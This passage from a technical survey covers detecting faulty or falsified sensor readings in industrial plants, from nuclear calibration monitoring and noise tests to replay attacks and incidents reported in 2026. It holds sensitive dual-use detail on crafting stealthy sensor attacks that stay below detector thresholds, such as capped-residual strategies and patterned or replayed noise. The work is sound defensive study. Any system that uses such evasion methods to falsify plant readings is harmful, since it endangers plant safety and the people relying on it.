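The test declares a fault when L reaches ln((1 − β)/α), where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β is the accepted chance of a miss. When L falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), the test declares the sensor healthy and resets L to zero. With α and β both at 1%, the limits are +4.6 and −4.6. For δ = 1, the test then needs about nine readings on average, while a test with a fixed number of readings needs 22 for the same error rates.

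However, the 1% applies to each decision, so a monitor that decides every nine seconds will raise a false alarm about every 15 minutes. For δ = 1, the sum grows by z − 0.5 per reading, as in the CUSUM with k = 0.5, but the CUSUM never goes below zero. If a fault begins when L is at −3, L usually has to rise back to zero first, which adds a few readings to the delay.

### Nuclear plants: checking calibration while the reactor runs

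Nuclear plant operators have a commercial reason to compare sensor readings with predictions. Technicians traditionally recalibrate pressure transmitters during refuelling outages, although about 90% hold their calibration for longer than a fuel cycle. On-line monitoring compares the readings with predicted values while the plant is running, so technicians need to recalibrate only the transmitters that seem to have drifted.

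The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned the University of Tennessee to write a three-volume technical review of the methods. According to *On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Extension* (Hines, 2009), the second volume covers three predictors: a neural network, kernel regression and the multivariate state estimation technique (MSET). All three are auto-associative, meaning they take the readings of a group of sensors and output a corrected value for each one.

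Kernel regression predicts sensor readings by averaging stored snapshots of past readings, weighted by their similarity to the current snapshot. For example, a model might store three snapshots from two tank gauges, (600, 600), (610, 610) and (620, 620). If the true level is 610 mm but the second gauge reads 616, a bell-shaped weighting 5 mm wide gives a prediction of 611.7 mm for both gauges. The faulty gauge then has a residual of only +4.3 mm instead of +6, and the healthy one has a residual of −1.7 mm instead of zero. Engineers call this effect spillover, and it can make the wrong gauge look faulty. MSET also predicts from stored snapshots, but its weights take into account how similar the snapshots are to each other. Engineers often apply the sequential probability ratio test to MSET's residuals.

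The NRC accepted on-line monitoring in 2000, subject to 14 stipulations, but US plants made little use of the approval. The industry found a few of the stipulations too restrictive and expensive, according to the Department of Energy's *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies*, a project abstract from the company Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS).

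In August 2021 the NRC accepted a method from AMS that is much simpler than MSET. According to the NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, it averages the readings of transmitters that measure the same quantity and flags any transmitter that strays too far from the average. Spillover occurs here too. If one of four transmitters drifts by 1%, the average moves by 0.25%, so that transmitter appears to be off by only 0.75%.

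The draft evaluation lists 35 ways the transmitters can fail and finds that drift monitoring can identify 31 of them. It also reports a comparison at Sizewell B, a British plant that ran on-line monitoring and manual calibration side by side. The two methods agreed in 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, monitoring flagged a transmitter that technicians then found to have no significant drift. In the other 0.5%, technicians found a transmitter out of calibration that monitoring had not flagged.

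Few transmitters drift, so the 0.5% represents a larger share of those that do. If about 10% of Sizewell B's calibrations showed that a transmitter needed adjustment, the share found in US data, then monitoring missed about one in 20 of those cases. The false alarms did little harm, because each one led only to a calibration that the plant would have carried out anyway.

Averaging cannot reveal a drift that affects every transmitter in a group equally. The NRC raised this with AMS, which found no such case in data on hundreds of transmitters. The method still requires technicians to calibrate at least one transmitter in each group within a maximum period, called a backstop interval.

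The first US deployment was at Vogtle Units 1 and 2, according to AMS. An undated AMS web page says that six reactor units have approval and that operators have applied for 11 more. These approvals cover how plants schedule calibration of pressure, level and flow transmitters. A plant can wait until its next outage to check a flagged transmitter, but a learned controller may act on a false reading within a second.

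### Cancelling what the monitor does not know

All the predictors described so far need parameter values for the particular plant, such as the tank's area. These values are often impossible to get in medicine, because every patient responds differently and there is little data on each one. In *Parameter-Invariant Monitor Design for Cyber Physical Systems*, Weimer, Ivanov and colleagues describe monitors that cancel the unknown parameters instead of estimating them.

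If a tank fills at a steady but unknown rate from an unknown starting level, computing y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ from three successive readings can still reveal a false one. The starting level and the rate cancel out, so the result is zero for 600, 601 and 602 mm and also for 300, 304 and 308 mm. A false jump of 5 mm in the middle reading changes the result to −10 mm in both cases.

The general method does this with a matrix F, whose columns are the patterns that the unknown parameters can add to the readings, scaled to unit length and at right angles to each other. Multiplying the readings y by I − FFᵀ removes everything those parameters could have produced. Dividing what remains by its own length removes the effect of the noise's unknown size. The monitor then tests the result against two hypotheses, normal operation and the event, and raises an alarm only if the data fits the event and does not fit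 normal operation. If the data fits neither, the monitor warns that its model is wrong, and if the data fits both, it warns that there is too little information to decide.

In theory, this gives every patient the same false alarm rate, provided the noise is independent and follows a bell curve. Weimer and colleagues report two clinical tests on recorded data. In the first, the monitor detected meals from the glucose readings of people with type 1 diabetes. They tuned it and three earlier detectors to about two false alarms a day. The monitor caught 86.9% of meals, compared with 73.4% to 79.4% for the others. Its false alarm rate was not constant, but it varied less from patient to patient than the other detectors' rates, and no patient had more than 3.7 false alarms a day.

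The second test used data from lung operations on infants, in which a shift of the breathing tube can leave only one lung working. At one false alarm an hour, the monitor predicted 88% of critical events, about 90 seconds before the oxygen reading at the patient's fingertip or similar site fell. A CUSUM detector at the same false alarm rate caught 18%. The CUSUM detector relied on a rough model with parameters fitted to each infant's noisy and incomplete data, and the model's predictions were too poor for any decision rule to work well.

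Both tests looked for events in the patient and relied on the sensor readings being genuine. Weimer and colleagues offer only preliminary results for attacked sensors. With redundant sensors and no noise, the monitor detects every attack, as long as enough untouched sensors remain to work out the true state. How well it performs with noise is an open question. In the meal detector, past glucose readings are columns of F, so false readings would change the patterns that the monitor cancels.

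### Learning the relations from normal data

Writing a balance equation for every sensor in a large plant takes a lot of expert work. A group from Singapore's Public Utilities Board spent months trying to derive a model of SWaT, the water-treatment testbed, and failed. *GeCos Replacing Experts* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents GeCo, a program that finds such equations automatically in recordings of normal operation.

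For each sensor or actuator, GeCo tries every combination of up to three process values in two kinds of formula, one that adds them and one that multiplies them. It fits each candidate by least squares and keeps the one with the smallest error. For the level of SWaT's raw-water tank, in millimetres, it found

next level = 1.0 × level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

This equation, learned from data, matches the physical balance. Its constant of 0.009 mm a second should be close to zero, and would add up to 32 mm an hour if GeCo ran the equation from its own predictions. The constant has little effect because each prediction starts from the latest reading.

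GeCo then runs a CUSUM on the absolute size of each residual. The allowance is the average residual in the training data plus one standard deviation. The threshold is the highest value the sum reached in training, multiplied by a safety factor. Each alarm is tied to a specific sensor, which helps operators find the cause. Six engineers each examined three real attacks with GeCo's help and misread one of the 18 cases.

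Wolsing and colleagues compared GeCo with five other detectors on four datasets: SWaT (36 attacks), the water-distribution testbed WADI (14), the power-generation testbed HAI (50) and BATADAL (14), which records a town's water network once an hour. Each cell gives the share of attacks detected, then the number of separate false alarms.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
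| GeCo | 86%, 4 | 79%, 0 | 90%, 8 | 100%, 0 |
| SIMPLE (four basic heuristics) | 75%, 18 | 64%, 8 | 88%, 4 | 71%, 4 |
| TABOR (timed state machines) | 56%, 27 | 57%, 3 | 46%, 4 | 14%, 2 |
| Invariant (mined logical rules) | 86%, 182 | 43%, 2 | 50%, 12 | 100%, 865 |
| Seq2SeqNN (neural predictor) | 75%, 36 | 64%, 7 | 26%, 14 | 14%, 1 |
| PASAD (matrix decomposition) | 44%, 14 | 36%, 3 | 16%, 51 | 79%, 32 |

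GeCo detected the most attacks on every dataset, tying with Invariant on two. The neural predictor did worse than GeCo's short equations throughout, so a more flexible model is not necessarily a better monitor. A combined set of 33 hand-written rules for SWaT, taken from earlier publications, caught 53% of the attacks with three false alarms.

The lead is less certain because the figures for the other detectors come from reimplementations, and some original publications reported better ones. The original Invariant paper, for example, reported detecting every attack on WADI. An attack also counts as detected even if the alarm covers only part of it, and on WADI, GeCo's alarm was on for only 32% of the time under attack.

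The safety factor matters most for anyone using GeCo. The team set it separately for each dataset, at 8.02 for HAI and between 1.32 and 1.42 for the others. They recommend starting at about 1.5 for a new plant, which would have been far too low for HAI. An operator with no recorded attacks can count false alarms while adjusting the factor, but cannot see how many attacks a higher value would miss. In a further test on a simulated chemical plant, GeCo detected all five attacks with default settings and raised no false alarms.

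Training can also be slow, because the number of combinations grows steeply with the number of process values. Training took 15 hours for SWaT on a machine with 128 processor threads, and 47 days for WADI, which has 122 process values. This is a serious obstacle for a plant that changes often, though checking a new set of readings takes less than two milliseconds.

### When the model no longer fits

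Every check in this section assumes that the model was built from true readings and that the plant still behaves as it did then. Plants wear, and even a small resulting error can matter. Suppose the pump that fills the tank weakens by 10%, but the Kalman filter still uses the old flow rate. The residual then averages −0.055 mm, only a tenth of a standard deviation. With h = 10, this raises the CUSUM's false alarm rate from one every 20 hours to about one every six hours.

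A slow drift in the gauge causes the opposite problem. If the reading drifts by 0.001 mm a second, the filter's estimate follows it almost as fast, and the residual averages 0.0055 mm. No practical threshold would detect this, yet after a day the reading is wrong by 86 mm. Comparing the reading with a second gauge would reveal the drift within about an hour, unless the second gauge were drifting in the same way.

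A model can quickly become inaccurate when people change how they operate the plant. Weimer and colleagues tested this in a university building in Stockholm, using monitors to detect an air vent stuck in one position. A detector built for an open window missed 10% of faults with the window open and 18.2% with it closed. The parameter-invariant monitor, which cancels out the unknown parameters, missed about 10% in both cases, as intended, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.2% with the window closed to 5.1% with it open.

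Some conditions never appear in the training data. The NRC's draft evaluation notes that a reactor in normal operation may never reach the pressure or level at which its safety systems should act. Good agreement at normal operating values does not prove that a transmitter is accurate at that setpoint. The AMS method therefore requires a separate assessment of the unused range, and a transmitter stays on its fixed calibration schedule if the assessment is not convincing.

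A leak also makes the model wrong. In the filling tank, a leak of 0.1 litres a second produces the same average residual as a frozen gauge. The low-variance test can distinguish them because a working gauge on a leaking tank still shows its usual noise.

Operators can retrain a model when the plant changes, but if the new data contains false readings, the model will learn to treat them as normal. Calibration against a reference instrument provides a separate check because it doesn't rely on the model or its training data. This is why the nuclear method keeps its backstop interval for calibration even when transmitters agree perfectly.

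## Readings whose noise has the wrong statistical shape

False readings with the same average and variance as true ones will pass the low-variance test and stay within most residual thresholds. Distribution-shape tests compare the noise in the readings with healthy noise on two properties that are harder to copy. The first is the shape of the histogram, including the tails, which show how often large errors occur. The second is the correlation between each reading and the ones before it, which ripples and filters create.

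### Tests of the histogram

Three common tests take a window of n residuals and ignore their order. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works with running totals. Let Fₙ(x) be the share of residuals in the window that are no larger than x, and F(x) the same share in normal operation. The statistic is the widest gap between the two:

D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

If the sensor is healthy, D exceeds 1.63/√n in about 1% of windows.

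Skewness and excess kurtosis each measure a single feature of the histogram. For residuals r with mean m and standard deviation s,

skewness = average of ((r − m)/s)³

excess kurtosis = average of ((r − m)/s)⁴ − 3

Skewness is positive when the largest errors are mostly upward, as on a nearly empty tank whose gauge cannot report less than zero. Excess kurtosis is positive when large errors are more common than in a bell curve, and negative when they are rarer. Both are zero for a bell curve, but in a window of n healthy residuals they differ from zero by chance, with standard errors of about √(6/n) for skewness and √(24/n) for excess kurtosis.

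### The right variance with the wrong noise

Suppose an attacker replaces the tank's level reading with 612.3 mm plus the output of an ordinary random number generator, which produces every value in its range equally often. The attacker sets the range from −0.87 to +0.87 mm so that the noise has the gauge's usual standard deviation of 0.5 mm.

In a bell curve, 78.9% of errors are below +0.40 mm. With the attacker's uniform noise the share is 73.2%. This is the widest gap, so D is about 0.057. With 200 readings the 1% threshold is 0.115, twice as large, and the test catches the false noise in only about one window in ten. The gap equals the threshold when

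n = (1.63 / 0.0572)² ≈ 810

At one reading per second, that takes 13 or 14 minutes, and the test then catches the attack in at least four out of five windows.

Uniform noise has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, compared with 0 for normal noise. With 200 readings, the standard error is √(24/200), or 0.35, so the difference is 3.5 standard errors. A test at the 1% level rejects normality beyond 2.6 standard errors, so about 110 readings would be enough. Kurtosis works well here because the two distributions differ in their tails. About 17 of 200 readings with normal noise would fall more than 0.87 mm from the average, compared with none for uniform noise with the same standard deviation.

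Kurtosis will miss false noise that differs in some other way, just as skewness misses uniform noise, which is symmetrical. Given enough readings, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect any difference in the histogram, but its threshold is valid only if the engineer took the normal mean and standard deviation from earlier data. If the engineer estimates them from the window being tested, the correct 1% threshold for 200 readings is about 0.073, and the number of readings needed falls from 810 to about 325. On a steady tank, rounding to steps of 0.1 mm is enough to put a healthy gauge's readings about 0.04 away from a smooth bell curve, so it is safer to compare new readings with recorded healthy ones.

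All these figures also assume that each reading's noise is independent of the last. If the noise is correlated, 200 readings carry less information, and a healthy window is more likely to look abnormal by chance. With a correlation of 0.9 from one second to the next, the standard error of the kurtosis rises from 0.35 to 0.76, so −1.2 is only 1.6 standard errors from normal. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is affected more, because the average of a healthy window now varies by about 0.3 standard deviations, which pushes D past 0.115 in roughly half of all windows.

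Keeping only every 30th reading makes the noise nearly independent again, but 200 readings then take 100 minutes to collect. As with the variance test, engineers can instead set the threshold from healthy windows of the same length. Even with a correct threshold, a test at the 1% significance level on successive 200-second windows raises about four false alarms a day.

### Noise in the wrong order

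If someone shuffles an hour of genuine noise, the histogram stays exactly the same, so none of these three tests can detect the change over that hour. The power spectrum can. It shows how much of the variance comes from slow fluctuations and how much from fast ones. For n residuals, the power at frequency f is

S(f) = |Σ r(k) e^(−2πifk)|² / n

where k is the time in seconds. With the correlation of 0.9, about 80% of the variance comes from fluctuations that take longer than 20 seconds. After shuffling, the share is 10%. A monitor that gets one reading a second can examine frequencies only up to 0.5 Hz, or one cycle every two seconds.

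Changes between readings can also reveal a partly broken converter. Salem and Topham (2023), in *Run-time integrity monitoring of untrustworthy analog front-ends*, divided each change in a converter's output by the time since the previous change. They trained a model on these slopes in healthy signals, then measured the share of new slopes that resembled them. For a simulated heart signal, flipping bit 5 of the converter's output in half the readings cut that share to 26.7%. Flipping bit 1, which changes the value much less, left it at 88.8%.

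Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare the histogram and the ordering in one test. It uses a similarity score, such as k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|²/2h²), which is 1 for identical samples and close to 0 for distant ones. The width h sets how close two samples must be to count as similar. Then

MMD² = average k among healthy samples + average k among new samples − 2 × average k between healthy and new samples

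For the uniform noise in the tank, with h = 0.5 mm, this is 0.577 + 0.557 − 2 × 0.564, or about 0.006. If the two distributions were the same, it would be zero, apart from chance. Engineers can estimate how large a chance result might be by mixing the two sets, splitting them at random many times and recalculating each time. This again requires independent samples. Each sample can also be a block of successive readings, so that the test compares their order too.

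There is no general rule for how long the blocks should be. *Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Marelli, Sui and colleagues, 2020) proves that a lasting change in a signal's statistics always shows up in blocks of some length, but may not show up in shorter ones. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker sets the sign of every second residual to the product of the signs of the two before it. Each residual still follows a bell curve and any two are independent, so the histogram and the spectrum look normal. But the product of each altered residual and the two before it is never negative. In a simulation, a test on blocks of three caught this attack, while a test on pairs missed it. Longer blocks need more readings and more computation, so a practical monitor has to limit their length.

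### Noise as a fingerprint

Even sensors of the same model have small manufacturing differences that affect their noise. Researchers have tried to identify each sensor by its noise, so that a substituted signal could be detected. *NoiSense* (2017) describes experiments on 44 sensors of six types in water systems, which were identified with up to 97% accuracy. For a level sensor, the method could be used only once the water was still.

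*NoisePrint* (Ahmed, Ochoa and colleagues, 2018) removed this restriction by taking the noise from the residuals of a Kalman filter. It divided the residuals into blocks of 120 readings and calculated eight features of each, including the standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and two measures of the spectrum. A support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes of data, then classified each block as coming from the right sensor or not. On 14 days of data from the water-distribution testbed WADI, the accuracy for nine sensors ranged from 90.0% to 96.4%.

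These figures are less impressive than they look. Accuracy here counts correct rejections as well as correct identifications. If the test data contained equal numbers of blocks from all nine sensors, a classifier that always answered "wrong sensor" would be right 89% of the time. A live monitor that judged one block from each sensor every two minutes with 90% accuracy would make about 72 mistakes a day per sensor.

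Ahmed and colleagues also attacked two tank levels in SWaT. A constant bias of 10 mm set off all three detectors they compared: NoisePrint, a simple limit on the residual and a CUSUM. They then designed attacks to stay just below the residual limit and the CUSUM threshold. Only NoisePrint detected these attacks, with a reported accuracy of 100%. However, the attacks held the residual constant, which removed its usual noise, so a low-variance test on the residuals would also have caught them.

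Under the attack model, the attacker cannot learn the sensor's noise and add it to a false value, even though a fingerprint should guard against this attack. The model also excludes replay, because replayed readings contain the sensor's genuine noise. The results therefore do not show how well a fingerprint works against an attacker who imitates it.

*Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, a 2020 review, extended the identification work to ten ultrasonic level sensors of the same model. Three features of their noise were enough to tell them apart, and the review describes this fingerprint as stable over time. Other researchers have since studied attackers who add their own noise.

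### Randomness monitors on ground vehicles

Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020), in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, combined two tests that do not depend on the exact shape of the histogram. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether residuals are balanced around zero. It ranks them by size, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks of the positive ones (W⁺) and the negative ones (W⁻). For residuals of +0.4, −0.1, +0.6, +0.3 and −0.2 mm, the positive ranks are 4, 5 and 3, so W⁺ is 12 and W⁻ is 3. With n healthy residuals, each sum has

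average = n(n + 1)/4 and variance = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24

For a window of 100, the average is 2,525 and the standard deviation is 291. At a false alarm rate of 5% per test, the alarm goes off if the smaller sum is below 1,955.

The runs test checks the order of the residuals. A run is an unbroken series of rises or an unbroken series of falls. For n independent residuals, the number of runs has

average = (2n − 1)/3 and variance = (16n − 29)/90

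A window of 100 readings should contain about 66 runs, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The paper's formula uses the 99 changes between readings instead, but this lowers the expected number by less than one run.

The team designed two attacks that would not make existing detectors fire more often. One shifted the residuals' average away from zero but reduced their spread. The other made the residual repeatedly rise three times and then fall once, which produces only about 50 runs in 100 readings, nearly four standard deviations too few. The table shows how often each test fired in a simulation of attacks on a vehicle's speed sensor, with every test set to a false alarm rate of 5%.

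| Test | No attack | Shifted average, smaller spread | Repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 3.9% | 99.8% | 3.8% |
| Runs | 4.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| Limit on the residual | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| CUSUM | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

The simulated vehicle took 20 readings a second, so a 5% false alarm rate means about one a second. The monitor therefore treats a sensor as compromised only if its alarm rate over a longer period is too high.

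Bonczek and colleagues repeated the attacks on a real ground vehicle by spoofing its heading sensor. The vehicle drove between four points at 0.15 metres a second and was supposed to avoid an area marked with tape. It entered the area under both attacks, and the limit on the residual detected neither. The Wilcoxon test's alarm rate rose during the attack with the shifted average, and the runs test's alarm rate rose during the attack with the pattern.

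The comparison with CUSUM is somewhat unfair because the version tested adds up the absolute size of the residuals, so it cannot distinguish a steady upward error from ordinary scatter. A CUSUM with separate sums for high and low readings would probably have caught the shifted average too. It would be less likely to catch the repeating pattern, where the runs test adds most.

An attacker who knows both tests can still do damage, but less. The attacker's best strategy is to push some residuals up to the detector's limit and keep the rest just below zero. The Wilcoxon test allows 29% of residuals to be at the limit in a very long window, and 37% in a window of 100 at the 5% setting. For the tank's Kalman filter, which has a limit of 1.66 mm, the 37% cap cuts the largest average residual from 1.66 to 0.61 mm. The estimated level would then drift from the truth by about 400 mm an hour instead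 of 1,080, which is still enough to empty or flood the tank. Combining these tests with the two-sided CUSUM works better, because with h = 10 the CUSUM would catch an average residual of 0.61 mm (1.1 standard deviations) within about 20 seconds.

Going too long without an alarm can also be a sign of an attack. When the noise is healthy and independent, a three-sigma limit on one reading a second raises about ten false alarms an hour. An hour with none would happen by chance about once in 16,000 hours. A more careful attacker therefore triggers alarms at the usual rate.

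Bonczek and Bezzo (2021), in *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, designed a serial detector for such attackers. It starts with the chi-square statistic g, which combines the residuals of all sensors, and calculates the change from one reading to the next:

d(k) = g(k) − g(k − 1)

The detector tracks how often d is unusually large and how often it changes sign. With independent readings, d should change sign two-thirds of the time, because the second of three random values is the highest or lowest in four of the six possible orders. The detector keeps a running estimate of each rate, so the vehicle does not need to store a window of past readings.

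Bonczek and Bezzo tested the detector only in simulation, on a vehicle with a speed sensor and a heading sensor. One attack squeezed the values of g into an unusual distribution while existing detectors kept raising alarms at their normal rates. The serial detector caught it from the size of the changes. Another attack kept the sizes normal but put the values in a pattern, which the detector caught from the rate of sign changes. They call their attacks primitive and recommend using the detector alongside existing ones. With a single sensor, residuals of +1.5 mm and −1.5 mm give the same g, because g depends on squared residuals, so the detector cannot tell a one-sided error from a balanced one.

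### Blocked pressure lines in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers were using sensor noise to find physical faults long before these security studies. Turbulence, heat transfer and vibration make the pressure in a reactor system fluctuate constantly, according to *Maintenance of Process Instrumentation in Nuclear Power Plants*. A healthy pressure transmitter should reproduce these fluctuations up to a certain frequency, so if it stops reproducing the faster ones, something is slowing it down.

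The cause is often a blocked sensing line, the narrow tube that carries pressure from the process to the transmitter. Hashemian writes in *Application of Advanced Technology to Improve Plant Performance in Nuclear Power Plants* that these lines are 10 to 300 metres long and clog with sludge, boron and magnetite. He shows one in which deposits have closed about 40% of the flow path. Such a blockage can make some transmitters respond ten times more slowly. The effect is greatest on transmitters whose sensing element moves a long way for a given change in pressure, because more fluid has to pass through the blockage.

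A transmitter with a response time of τ seconds mainly passes fluctuations slower than 1/(2πτ) Hz. If a blockage raises τ from 0.1 to 1 second, this cut-off falls from 1.6 to 0.16 Hz and the spectrum narrows. The histogram also narrows, by an amount that depends on how much of the variance came from fast fluctuations. Its shape may not change, because noise that follows a bell curve still does so when a blockage only slows the response. The spectrum is therefore the better test for blockages, while the histogram helps engineers check the data first. Power Magazine describes recording about an hour of noise from each transmitter and checking its distribution for skewness before the main analysis.

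The danger is greatest when the line is completely blocked, because the transmitter may go on showing the trapped pressure, which looks normal until the real pressure changes. Hashemian reports that even partial blockages caused two French reactors to shut down automatically while the plants were changing their power output.

Ordinary maintenance can miss these faults. Hashemian's research for the NRC in the early 1990s found that some plants disconnected the transmitter from its sensing line before testing its response time, so the test could not reveal a blocked line. Hashemian works for AMS, the on-line monitoring company, so he has a commercial interest in the method. But *Reports within the Area of Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation* (Bergdahl, 2004), a technical report for the Swedish nuclear regulator, supports the main point by concluding that a static calibration cannot detect unwanted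 filtering or a slower response.

Noise analysis works best with much faster data than most controllers use. Hashemian gives a sampling rate of around 1,000 readings a second for measuring response times, compared with one a second or less for checking calibration. A monitor that receives one reading a second could still detect the large change in the example above, because the slowed transmitter's cut-off of 0.16 Hz is well below 0.5 Hz, the highest frequency the monitor can measure. It could easily miss a rise in τ from 0.1 to only 0.2 seconds, because the cut-off would fall only to 0.8 Hz and most of the lost fluctuations would be too fast for it to measure. To detect that change, the monitor needs faster readings, taken before any smoothing.

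### When healthy noise changes

The main objection to all these tests is that noise from healthy sensors changes too. In Bergdahl's laboratory tests, engineers at the Oskarshamn plant connected an analogue and a digital transmitter to the same pressure source. The spectra of the two signals agreed up to 1 Hz, but above that the digital transmitter showed much weaker fluctuations. An internal filter with a time constant of 0.125 seconds (a cut-off of about 1.3 Hz) probably explains most of the difference. A monitor trained on the old transmitter would flag its working replacement as faulty.

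Filtering can also hide an attack. If software averages every five readings before the monitor receives them, the excess kurtosis of the attacker's uniform noise moves from −1.2 to −0.24. In a window of 200, that is less than one standard error from zero, the value for normal noise.

Changes in operating conditions can also push the kurtosis past its limit. When the water in the tank is still, only the amplifier's noise remains, and the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.3 mm. Even if the noise follows a perfect bell curve in both states, a window split evenly between them has an excess kurtosis of +0.66, which exceeds the 1% limit for 400 readings. Temperature may matter less. If all the amplifier's noise were thermal, warming the amplifier from 10°C to 40°C would raise the total variance by only 4%, although heat can also affect a sensor in other ways.

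Engineers usually respond by conditioning the baseline, which means comparing each window only with healthy windows recorded under similar conditions. This deals with the change from filling to still water, but it takes a lot of data. Three operating states, four temperature bands and two filter settings require 24 baselines. To set a 1% threshold from 500 healthy windows of 200 seconds each, an engineer needs 28 hours of data per baseline, or four weeks in total. Rare conditions, such as an emergency shutdown, may never produce enough data.

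The monitor also relies on sensors and control signals to determine the operating conditions. If an attacker can falsify these so that a still tank appears to be filling, the monitor will accept more noise than it should. The information used to select the baseline therefore needs to reach the monitor by a separate path from the reading under test.

Ageing is harder to deal with. Ahmed and colleagues recommend retraining after every maintenance cycle. They hypothesize that a worn sensor will still have a distinct fingerprint after retraining, but their identification data covered only two weeks. Retraining also conflicts with the use of noise analysis to detect blocked sensing lines in nuclear plants. Deposits build up slowly, so the blockage becomes part of any baseline that follows gradual changes. An engineer can avoid this by keeping the original baseline from a line known to be clear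 and replacing it only after a physical inspection.

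## Substituted readings that look normal

An attacker who replays a sensor's own past readings does not need to imitate its noise, because the recording already has the histogram, tails and spectrum of a working sensor. A test that only examines incoming data can therefore miss the replay, no matter how well it is designed. Some defences make small random changes to the process and check whether the readings respond.

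### Replay and stealthy attacks

*Replay Attack Detection Based on Parity Space Method for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes replay attacks as having two stages. The attacker first records sensor readings for a while, then sends the recording in place of the live readings to hide interference with the equipment. The attacker may also replay the old commands to the monitor so that they match the old readings. The attacker needs access to the data path but not a model of the plant.

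An attack is stealthy against a given detector if its false readings keep that detector's statistic below its threshold. An attack that is stealthy against one detector may therefore set off another. In *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018) describe the much stronger statistical-duplicate attack, in which the attacker knows the system completely and can generate endless new readings with the same statistics as the real ones. They also prove that attackers who learn a linear plant's behaviour from its data can do better than a replay attack.

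A model-based monitor might seem safe from replay, because it predicts each reading from the current commands. Khazraei, Kebriaei and Salmasi (2019), in *An Optimal Linear Dynamic Detection Method for Replay Attack in Cyber-Physical Systems*, show why it often is not. Take the water tank and its Kalman filter, and let d(k) be the gap between the level the filter predicts now and the level it predicted at the same point in the recording. The filter receives the same readings both times, so the gap follows

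d(k+1) = (1 − c) × (1 − K) × d(k)

where K is the filter's gain and c is the share of the estimated level error that the controller corrects each second. With a gain of 0.18 and c = 0.1, the gap shrinks by 26% a second, and only 5% of it is left after ten seconds. From then on, the residuals are nearly the same as the ones the monitor accepted during the recording, and the alarm rate falls back to the ordinary false alarm rate. In a system with several variables, a matrix replaces (1 − c)(1 − K). In some systems that matrix makes the gap grow, and replay then gives itself away.

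### Why passive tests fail against a perfect copy

The problem is not specific to Kalman filters. Let Z be everything the monitor receives over some period, including readings, commands and timestamps.

- **Premise 1:** the monitor decides whether to raise an alarm from Z alone.
- **Premise 2:** Z has the same joint distribution during the attack as in normal operation.
- **Conclusion:** the chance of an alarm during the attack equals the false alarm rate.

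Any detector is a rule that raises an alarm for some values of Z and not for others. If every value is as likely during the attack as in normal operation, an alarm is equally likely in both cases. Lowering the threshold does not help, because it raises the false alarm rate as much as the detection rate.

A similar limit applies if the copy is slightly imperfect. Let D be the largest difference that the attack makes to the probability of any event in Z. Then

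chance of detection ≤ false alarm rate + D

If D is 5%, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate will catch the attack at most 6% of the time over that period.

The second premise includes the word "joint" because the readings have to fit the commands as well as each other. If the attacker replays readings from a steady tank while the operator opens the inlet, the reported level stays flat when it should rise. Zhao and colleagues note that replay is easy to detect while a process is changing, so they assume the attacker waits until it is steady.

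A monitor that keeps an archive of past readings can search it for stretches that repeat exactly. With noise of 0.5 mm and a rounding step of 0.1 mm, two healthy readings of the same level match about 5.6% of the time. If the noise is independent, the chance that 20 readings in a row match a given earlier stretch is about one in 10²⁵, so even a year's archive should produce no false matches. This check takes little compute, but it catches only exact copies, and it does not work on a coarse sensor that reports the same value all day.

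Every defence has to break one of the two premises. The table shows which one, and where the defence stops working.

| Defence | Premise it breaks | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Random signal added to commands or setpoints | Same distribution, because an old recording cannot respond to a new signal | The attacker knows the signal, or also replays the commands to the monitor |
| Parity-space test | Same distribution, because the record contains a join between live and recorded data | The join has left the monitor's window |
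| Search for exact repeats | Same distribution, because healthy noise does not repeat itself | The copy is not exact |
| Hardware authentication | Decision from Z alone, because the monitor also learns which device sent the reading | The value was false before the device measured it |
| Separate sensor | Decision from Z alone, because the monitor gains a reading from outside the attacker's reach | One cause affects both sensors |

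### Stuxnet and the attacks of 2026

The standard example of replay is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged a uranium-enrichment plant in Iran by changing the speed of its centrifuges. Zhao and colleagues cite it as a replay attack that did severe damage while staying hidden. Replay made the deception fairly simple, but the sabotage still required detailed knowledge of centrifuges.

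More recent intruders have mostly not faked normal readings. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reviews about forty incidents that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Most involved phishing, backdoors or ransomware, and only a handful reached machinery. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder switched two sets of refrigeration valves to manual and fixed them open, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors. The intruder also locked the operators out by changing the controller's password. The article mentions no false readings.

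Two other attacks on water systems failed before changing anything. ZionSiphon, malware that targets Israeli water and desalination plants, was meant to raise chlorine levels and pressure, but a programming error made it delete itself. In Monterrey, Mexico, an intruder tried to guess passwords for the water utility's industrial gateway but never got past it.

Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has used the manufacturer's configuration software to connect to exposed PLCs in government facilities, water systems and energy sites. The FBI found manipulated data on operators' displays. It is unclear from the article whether the intruders replayed old readings or entered new ones. False values like these could also reach a learned controller that takes its data from the supervisory system.

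These accounts suggest that changing valves or settings is more common than falsifying readings, but they are individual cases and can't be used to estimate a rate. They also likely undercount falsified readings, because operators have no reason to investigate when a replay succeeds. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes coordinated attacks on 30 renewable-energy sites and a large heat and power plant, but the number of intrusions doesn't show how often readings are falsified, since an intruder can disrupt a site without altering its sensor data.

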